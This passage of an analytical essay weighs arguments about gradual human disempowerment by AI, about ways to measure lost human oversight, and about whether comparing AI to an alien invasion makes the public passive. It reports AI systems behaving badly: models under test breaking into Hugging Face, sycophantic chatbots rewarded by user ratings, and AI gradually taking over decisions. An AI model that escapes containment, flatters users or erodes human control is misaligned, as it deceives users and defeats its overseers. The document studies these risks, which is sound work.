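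Jedlička also thinks the biggest upheaval could come before the technology does. "Technological singularity" often means the point at which AI starts to improve beyond human control or understanding. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation of such AI provokes a response strong enough to redirect AI development. Depositors who expect their bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. People who expect an uncontrollable AI might likewise change what happens, in this case by stopping anyone from building it.

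Jedlička overstates how passive people are in these accounts. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and revolution, but argue that a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could put them down. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens whose resistance to surveillance leads the government to watch them more closely, and her model allows for temporary recoveries. But in both papers resistance nearly always fails or makes matters worse, and Jedlička is right that this needs more argument than they give.

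David Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit and others, had made part of that argument in an interview with Rob Wiblin in August 2025. He imagined that 30 or 40 per cent of people had no jobs and could spend their days blocking roads. A government might feel it had to crack down to keep the country running, and it would no longer need to let people move freely so they could get to work. Politicians would promise to protect jobs, but competition with other countries would make the promise hard to keep. This is a guess about how governments would behave, and a crackdown can also bring down a government. Jedlička accepts part of the point, writing that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades.

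A strike works best while the employer still needs the strikers. In the invented state, the same strike did about eight times more damage to the yearly budget in year 0 than in year 20. People can therefore resist most effectively at the start, when they have lost little and have the least reason to be angry. This makes Jedlička's idea more useful than a prediction of unrest, because people who act on what they expect can act while they still have bargaining power. The nonprofit groups that sued five AI developers in November 2026 tried to do this by asking the court to stop systems that nobody had built yet.

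### Whether aligned AI would protect people

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises another objection. If AI does what its owners want, the money it earns belongs to people, because people own the companies and the chips. They can have AI invest this money, and governments can tax it and share it out. AI may produce most films and books, but people will still be the paying audience. They will also have truthful AI advisers, smarter than any human, to warn them when a policy is leading to disaster.

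With such advice, the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies should see their loss of power coming. Davidson expects them to be able to agree on how to stop it because there are so few of them. A slow process would also give everyone time to study it and respond with AI's help. Davidson adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing many decisions to a well-aligned AI might be a great improvement. Davidson thinks scenarios in which alignment succeeds and everyone still loses power are about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

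Kulveit replied in the comments that property is only as secure as the state that protects it. This matters more when people can't work, because they have no wages to fall back on if they lose their investments. Owning something also doesn't guarantee control over it. Britain's tax office collects money in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Duvenaud makes a similar point about eighteenth-century English aristocrats, who owned the land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth.

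One reader objected to the royal example because English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II was driven from the throne. The objection is fair, and it makes the history look more like a violent takeover than a gradual slide. The aristocrats are still an example of gradual loss, since they kept their lives and land while their share of the country's wealth shrank.

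Kulveit also asked whom a government's AI would serve. If it serves the state as an institution, ministers may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the republic turns into a dictatorship. Davidson wondered why ministers wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals. One of Kulveit's co-authors suggested that leaders might notice and not mind, because they could be rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI took over. Others would then have to make the same bargain to keep up.

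An AI that is loyal to its user can also reduce somebody else's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in simple simulated worlds that contained an assistant, a person it helped and a bystander. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to work out its user's goal and achieve it, the bystander lost influence in 96 per cent of the worlds. When it tried instead to increase its user's power to act, the bystander lost influence in 27 per cent. Simulations this simple are weak evidence of how often this would happen in real life, but they do show that giving everyone a loyal assistant would not necessarily protect everyone.

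Davidson's essay also makes the best case for the other side, that people may not want truthful advisers. Customers like to hear that they are right, governments like AI that justifies their policies, and companies may sell both what they want. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgment or lead them to act against their values. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these effects.

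These conversations also seemed to become more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't say why, and the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed. Most of the risky conversations were about private matters such as relationships, and the researchers usually couldn't see what users did afterwards. So the study is weak evidence about whole societies, but the high ratings fit OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, where users' approval probably encouraged flattery.

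Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that all humans will lose power, because the people who control the leading AI systems would have good advice and strong reasons to follow it. Duvenaud admitted to Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep collecting a small income forever. The objection is much weaker for people who own no shares. Davidson agrees that power could become extremely concentrated, and most people would then already have suffered the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

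### Noticing a slow loss

Gradual change gives people time to compare countries, try out policies and drop the ones that don't work, which a sudden invasion would not. But there is no particular day when people have to respond. In the invented state, people's share of the revenue falls from 80 to 10 per cent over twenty years, an average of 3.5 points a year, so no single budget looks like an emergency. Duvenaud also expects a possibly long period of cheap goods and excellent services before people have to compete with machines for land or electricity, so comfort would not show that people were still in control.

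Waiting for clear evidence is risky because the loss may be hard to reverse. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux points to lost skills and the cost of removing AI, the same problems the hospital had. He adds that the AI systems in charge would have to agree to give power back. People therefore need measurements that change before the loss becomes hard to reverse.

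Counting the firms that use AI isn't enough to measure how much influence people have lost. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that programmers who let AI write all their code haven't necessarily lost power and may be able to do more than before. RAND suggests tracking how often people overrule AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. Suppose a bank's loan officers used to overrule 8 per cent of the AI's recommendations and now overrule 1 per cent. Either the AI has improved or the officers have stopped checking its recommendations. The bank could find out by slipping in 100 recommendations that are plainly wrong. Catching 95 would show that the officers are still doing their job, while catching only 30 would show that the AI is in effect making the decisions.

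Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose counting the groups that can settle a decision. They call a group decisive if its members can determine the outcome together, and minimal if losing any one member would end that ability. On a board of five people who decide by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive group, so there are ten such groups. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten groups is entirely human. A third replacement looks the same as the first two, but it leaves no all-human group able to decide anything and lets the three AI systems decide everything.

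This count can miss an AI that has no vote but chooses the options. If it reduces a hundred possible plans to three before the board meets, five human directors may vote freely without hearing of the plan they would have preferred. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as a separate way of losing influence. A board could check for it by occasionally having people draw up their own list and seeing which good options the AI left out.

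*Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index for culture that covers who produces cultural works, who selects what people see, how much of their social time people spend with each other, and how varied AI-made culture is compared with human culture. The selection part counts human editors only if they can overrule the algorithm and do so often enough. A low score would be a warning, but the score alone couldn't show whether people had lost influence or simply preferred what AI made.

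The most useful measures of human influence over the economy and the state would be labour's share of national income, the share of government revenue that depends on people's work, and how long essential services could run during a general strike. Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to record AI's share of output separately from labour and capital. Labour's share in the United States has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, so a long fall would stand out. A fall alone would not prove that people were losing influence, because they might be living well on shares they owned and controlled. But it would be strong evidence if strikes also lost their effect and human overseers missed more of the errors planted to test them. Surveys in early 2026 found that AI had barely changed employment, so most workers can still strike with some effect.

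Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in fields such as government and defence, along with checks on whether an organisation could still return decisions to people. A parliament could do something similar for public finances by passing a law now that requires a public inquiry and a vote on automation taxes once people's work and spending supply less than half of government revenue. In the invented state, if that share fell steadily, the law would take effect in the ninth year, when a strike would still hurt the budget.

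## Whether the invasion framing makes people passive

A parliament will pass such a law only if its voters think they have some say in how AI develops. Critics worry that people who keep hearing about AI as an approaching force will conclude they have no say. Passivity means doing less about a danger than one could because one thinks that humans have no choice about it or that it is someone else's responsibility. Doing little because the danger looks small is complacency, which talking about AI as one more gradual technology may encourage.

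### Four charges against the comparison

People often conflate four complaints about the invasion framing. The first is that it encourages fatalism, because nobody can turn an alien fleet around and people who picture AI as one may give up. The second is that the picture contains no engineers, investors or ministers, so listeners stop asking who decided what. The third is that people may focus on defence, such as better computer security, instead of on whether and how companies should build the technology. The fourth is that a fleet has an arrival date, so people may put off acting until that date is close.

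A country can be passive in one of these ways but not the others. A country that spends heavily to protect its power stations from rogue AI is not fatalistic, but it may never have debated whether to let companies train such an AI.

The charges rest on much the same argument:

1. Comparing AI to an alien arrival places the cause of the danger outside human choice.
2. People who see the cause that way see fewer things they could do about it.
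3. People who see fewer options do less.
4. So people who hear the comparison do less about AI than they would have done otherwise.

Anyone can check premise 1 by reading what the speakers say. Premises 2 and 3 are about listeners, and even if both are true, the conclusion may not follow, because the comparison may also frighten people into acting. Suppose 1,000 people read a plain description of AI, 400 of them come to think the danger is serious, and 20 per cent of those 400 write to their representative. That makes 80 letters. Another 1,000 people hear the alien comparison, which worries 600 of them but leaves them less hopeful, so only 15 per cent of the 600 write. That makes 90 letters, so the representative receives more even though the worried people are more passive. If only 10 per cent wrote, there would be 60 letters and the critics would be right. Jedlička's idea that people who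 expect an uncontrollable AI may rise up to stop it also depends on fear outweighing hopelessness.

### Salvaggio's "system from nowhere"

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, argues that much public language about AI leaves out the people who make it. *The System From Nowhere*, an essay in Salvaggio's newsletter Cybernetic Forests, uses the phrase "system from nowhere" to describe how people treat AI as a force that emerged by itself and ignore that somebody consciously designed it.

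The essay's main example is the news coverage of July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face. The New York Times and The Washington Post wrote in headlines that the models "went rogue", and Wired wrote that they "escaped containment". Salvaggio objects that these headlines leave out OpenAI's own decisions. The company had trained a model to program well and find security holes, then removed the safeguards against hacking and ran the test on a machine with a live network connection. Readers who know this will probably see incompetence rather than the rebellion the headlines suggest, as LeCun did when he blamed leaky sandboxes.

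The headlines are an imperfect example because all three name OpenAI, so an angry reader would know where to complain. But they omit what OpenAI did, and without that information the reader can't tell whether to demand better test procedures, a ban on such tests, or nothing.

Official definitions of AI have drifted in the same direction, as Salvaggio argued in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, wrote the earliest of the four that Salvaggio compares:

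| Definition | What it says about people |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans define the objectives, and systems "are designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| OECD, revised 2023 | Objectives may be "explicit or implicit", and systems simply differ in autonomy |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Objectives as in 2023, but systems are again "designed to operate" with varying autonomy |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Systems "perceive, learn and act"; no designers and no objectives |

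The UN panel's report also states that chatbots "have developed sycophancy". Salvaggio disagrees, saying that companies strengthened the tendency by training models on human ratings, and that executives released the resulting models. In their introductory letter, the panel's two chairs write that humans "do not control these systems". Salvaggio thinks such language treats humanity as "passive observers" of AI's "inevitable arrival", and fears that governments without their own AI researchers will copy it into their policies.

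Salvaggio's table shows that the drift has not been steady, since the European Union put designers back in. The EU case also suggests that a definition matters less than Salvaggio thinks. A law's definition determines which products it covers, and other articles determine who has to obey. Nothing in the AI Act states that humans define an AI's objectives, yet the European Commission can still use it to fine makers. The UN panel's report has no such articles to make up for its wording, so Salvaggio's complaint is stronger there. But Salvaggio also quotes, with approval, a sentence from that report that attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

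It was also reasonable to stop writing that humans define the objectives, because a trained system can have an objective that nobody defined. One AI learned to run to the right when its makers wanted it to collect a coin. Salvaggio accuses the panel of mistaking engineered behaviour for emergent behaviour, but GPT-4o's sycophancy was a bit of both, since OpenAI chose the reward signals but not the flattery. A fair definition could say that companies build these systems by training them, and that the systems may end up with objectives their makers did not intend.

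Salvaggio cites the UN's climate panel as a model of better language because it keeps repeating that human activity causes global warming. The parallel is good, but it also shows that correctly naming people as the cause may achieve little. The panel has done so for decades, and emissions rose for most of that time.

Salvaggio sees passivity in the people who build AI. One person who signed a petition by AI executives and developers commented that the debate inside the companies was whether AI would be "advancing itself past our control in two years or four". Salvaggio calls this "an argument of incredible passivity", because the people making it are the ones advancing AI. The Cybernetic Forests essay also describes a loop in which engineers believe they are building an intelligence, so when a model writes decent code, they let it write theirs. Giving up that control then seems to confirm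 that the intelligence is taking over.

This could happen, and it would be more serious than any passivity among newspaper readers. But competition explains the same behaviour, regardless of how people view AI's intelligence. A firm whose rival lets AI write its code has a reason to follow, even if everyone there thinks of AI as a fancy calculator. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing firms under similar pressure whose staff think about AI differently.

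Salvaggio criticises all language that leaves people out, whether the speaker is frightened or excited. Neither piece mentions aliens. Hinton's and Harari's comparisons are less open to this criticism than the headlines, since both mention that people are making the aliens. The 2014 comparison to a message from space is closer to the language Salvaggio criticises.

### What the speakers ask for

The obvious objection is that people who compare AI to an alien arrival are trying to alert others. The 2014 joke was about humanity waiting for the arrival date, and most people who tell versions of it go on to ask for regulation.

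Rosenberg is a hard case for this reply because he says that no innovation has ever been contained, which is close to fatalism about whether AI will come. Yet he still asks for rules on what companies may do with it. He therefore doesn't fit the charge that the comparison makes people give up, though he fits quite well the charge that it moves attention away from whether to build AI.

Harari separates development from deployment, which leaves people a choice, but he accepts development and puts the main decision after it. That is late if the danger begins inside the company, where staff already use unreleased models for research. But Harari's proposed tax on large AI investments would also affect development, and Hinton wants to slow development, so people can use the invasion comparison without thinking only about defence.

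These men are poor evidence of how the framing affects their audiences, though. People who give speeches about AI are unusually active to begin with, and a speaker can call for action in a way that leaves listeners feeling helpless.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) looked for this combination in three manifestos. The first was by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The second was by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster technological progress. The third was by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does to marginalised groups. The paper compared how each manifesto describes the future, the social order, the role of science and the scope for human choice.

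Oldenburg and Papyshev found determinism in the writing of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR, although all three call for action. MIRI presents catastrophe as nearly certain unless countries create an "off switch" for AI development. Andreessen treats free markets as the only road to prosperity. DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist it. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that in each case the future looks fixed unless people adopt the one remedy the writers prefer.

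"Determinism" seems too strong a word for a prediction that includes "unless". A surgeon who says a patient will lose a leg unless she operates today is urging action, though she is also discouraging the patient from asking about other treatments. So this reading gives some support to the worry that dramatic warnings narrow the options, and rather less to the worry that they make people give up. It covers only one text from each camp, and two researchers' interpretation of a manifesto can't show how its readers respond.

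### How audiences respond

Few people seem to think of AI as alien. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected nearly 12,000 Americans' own metaphors for AI between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The largest were a tool and a brain, at 10 per cent each, and a search engine, at 9 per cent. No group was about aliens. The nearest were a lifeform that may grow beyond human control and an unexplored realm such as the ocean or outer space, at 2 per cent each. About a tenth of the answers fitted no group, and a few of those may have compared AI to aliens.

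So if the public is passive about AI, the alien comparison is unlikely to be the main reason, though it could still affect those who do hear it. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who read about crime described as a virus preferred rehabilitation, while those who read about it described as a beast preferred punishment. Metaphors for AI might also change which policies people favour.

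The best evidence on action comes from Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by a fictitious politician, who described what AI and automation would do to the economy and promised matching policies. A control group of 3,304 read no statement. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org.

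| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | no significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI shifts people's preferences but reduces mobilisation. Their table supports a narrower conclusion. People who read the pessimistic statement, which said AI would destroy jobs, wanted more government action, and their willingness to sign something did not fall significantly. Readers of the balanced statement also wanted more intervention but were less willing to ask for it. That looks like the passivity of people who expect someone else to act. Perhaps a politician who weighs both sides and promises sensible policies sounds like someone already dealing with the problem, though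 the researchers did not test this.

On this evidence, critics of alarming language should worry more about the calm alternatives. But the effects were small and short-lived. Only about 3 per cent of participants signed a petition, and when the researchers questioned 2,991 of them again about two months later, the differences in policy views had disappeared. The statements were also about jobs, and people may respond differently to a threat to their species.

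The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of arrival dates in a March 2024 survey of 2,440 American adults, as UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports. Three groups read that experts expected AI able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group got no date. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing work, perhaps because it seemed more believable than the others. If a distant date encouraged people to wait, that group should have worried least. Support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income hardly changed with any of the dates.

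This counts equally against the idea that a date makes people wait and the hope that a close date will rouse them. But with four groups of 610 people each, the survey would often miss a true difference of less than about 8 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, and the effects Battiston and colleagues found were mostly smaller than that. The experiment also didn't give anyone the choice between acting now and acting later, which is what the charge of passivity is about.

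Campaigners who want stricter AI rules have tested which warnings people find most persuasive. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn at random from 18 messages on six themes. From each set, participants picked the messages most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Jobs ranked first, closely followed by children, and existential risk ranked last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

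Some message has to come last in a ranking like this, even if every message works. If job messages moved 25 per cent of people to act and extinction messages moved 20 per cent, extinction would come last, but a campaign could still use it to good effect. The participants also only predicted their own behaviour, which people often do badly. Trippenbach and colleagues offer psychological reasons for the result, such as people's reluctance to think about death, but they admit that nobody has tested these for AI. In their discussion groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. In the team's earlier research in five countries, people had described AI as something that happens to them, so they evidently can feel this way without a story about aliens.

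AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* comes closest to testing the comparison. The researchers showed people arguments that AI could cause human extinction or something comparable, along with a control argument, and asked how likely they thought such an outcome was. One argument treats AI as a "second species" and, according to *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, starts from humans' dominance over other animals. Hinton makes a similar argument.

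The second-species argument raised people's estimates of the risk less than arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of hand, such as people building catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. So a speaker who wants to alarm an audience may do better with an argument that includes human activity. The effects were modest. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that in the main round, 20 per cent of responses moved up, 15 per cent moved down and 65 per cent didn't move. The survey measured beliefs about risk, and people can raise their estimates without doing anything about the risk.

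### Complacency about a gradual technology

If the alien picture is a problem because it leaves people out, the natural remedy is to describe AI as a technology that people make. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social problems, recommends this in *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026). It advises speakers to always mention the people and institutions behind AI. It also advises them to distinguish AI from human thinking, which it says reduces fatalism and fear.

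FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes part of the evidence for this advice, three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants spent at least 30 seconds on a short message before answering questions, and a control group went straight to the questions. Two messages explained how people choose the data, design the programs and interpret the results. They reduced agreement that AI works without people by 4.4 and 6.2 per cent, though one reduction was only marginally significant. The surveys also asked about support for regulation and whether society could reduce bias in AI, but the graphs for these two messages cover only the belief that AI works without people.

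The change was larger in group discussions and interviews, where participants read that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data and has no awareness or consciousness. According to FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), this immediately moved them from seeing AI as an external force taking over society to seeing it as something humans can control. People who had expected AI to take over one day seemed reassured. FrameWorks counts this as a success because existential fears no longer distract people from harms such as biased policing.

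This result is worrying for anyone who takes the larger danger seriously. Whether AI is conscious has little to do with whether it could take over, and the models that broke into Hugging Face did not need feelings to do it. The participants may have gained a sense of control and lost a reasonable fear for a reason that doesn't justify the change. Even if people can control a technology, they may not be doing so.

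Good news about AI can have a similar effect. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an older survey experiment in which people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than people who read about it as a Pandora's box. The Pandora's box framing is fairly close to the invasion framing, because both present a danger that nobody can reverse once it has arrived. Its readers were less favourable to AI when asked about developing, funding and banning it, so they were not simply indifferent. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect on their own.

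None of these studies used a message that described AI as dangerous, gradual and made by people. The optimistic messages were that things would go well, and FrameWorks told people that AI has no mind. A description of AI as a technology doesn't have to include either claim, so it may not make people complacent.

### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the alien comparison. A good one would have to separate two things that the comparison combines, an origin outside human choice and an arrival on a single date. Researchers could do this with four short texts about the same danger:

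| | On one date | In stages |
|---|---|---|
| AI is like aliens on their way | A fleet lands in about five years | Small ships land every few months, each crew cleverer than the last |
| Named companies are building AI | The companies switch on a superintelligence in about five years | The companies release a better model every few months until one is a superintelligence |

The text at the bottom right is the "gradual technology" condition. A fifth group would read something unrelated. All four texts about AI should be equally long and give the same chance of disaster, because otherwise the researchers might only learn that people respond more to larger dangers.

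Participants would then estimate the danger and say whether they think society can do anything about it. The researchers could adapt FrameWorks' questions for this. Participants would also write down who, if anyone, could change what happens, and divide $100 of public money between defences against AI and control over how companies build it. Finally, they could send a real letter to their representative immediately, ask for a reminder in six months, or do neither. The researchers would count the letters and contact everyone again two months later to see which effects had lasted.

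Each charge predicts a different pattern. If the comparison makes people fatalistic, readers of both alien texts should think society can do less, and send fewer letters, than readers of the company texts. If it makes people forget who decides, readers of the alien texts should name fewer companies and officials. If it turns them towards defence, they should divide the money differently. If a single date makes people wait, readers of the alien and company texts that give one should choose the reminder more often. If the gradual technology text makes people complacent, its readers should rate the danger lower and send fewer letters, even if they are confident that society could do something.

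The number of letters sent is the most important measure, because readers of the fleet text could feel more helpless than the others and still send as many letters. In that case, the comparison would have made them gloomier without making them passive.

The experiment would need about 21,500 people, nearly twice as many as Battiston and colleagues surveyed. With about 4,300 people in each of the five groups, researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 45 to 42 per cent, which is about the size of the effects on petitions in that survey. If only 3 per cent of people sent a letter, researchers could reliably detect a fall to 2 per cent with groups of that size, but would usually miss a fall to 2.5 per cent.

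Even then, participants would have read one text once, whereas a minister may hear the comparison at every conference for years. A survey of the public would also include hardly any ministers or chief executives, whose fatalism can do far more damage than an ordinary reader's. Researchers could run a smaller version of the study with legislators' staff, who are numerous enough to recruit and who help decide which letters their employers answer.
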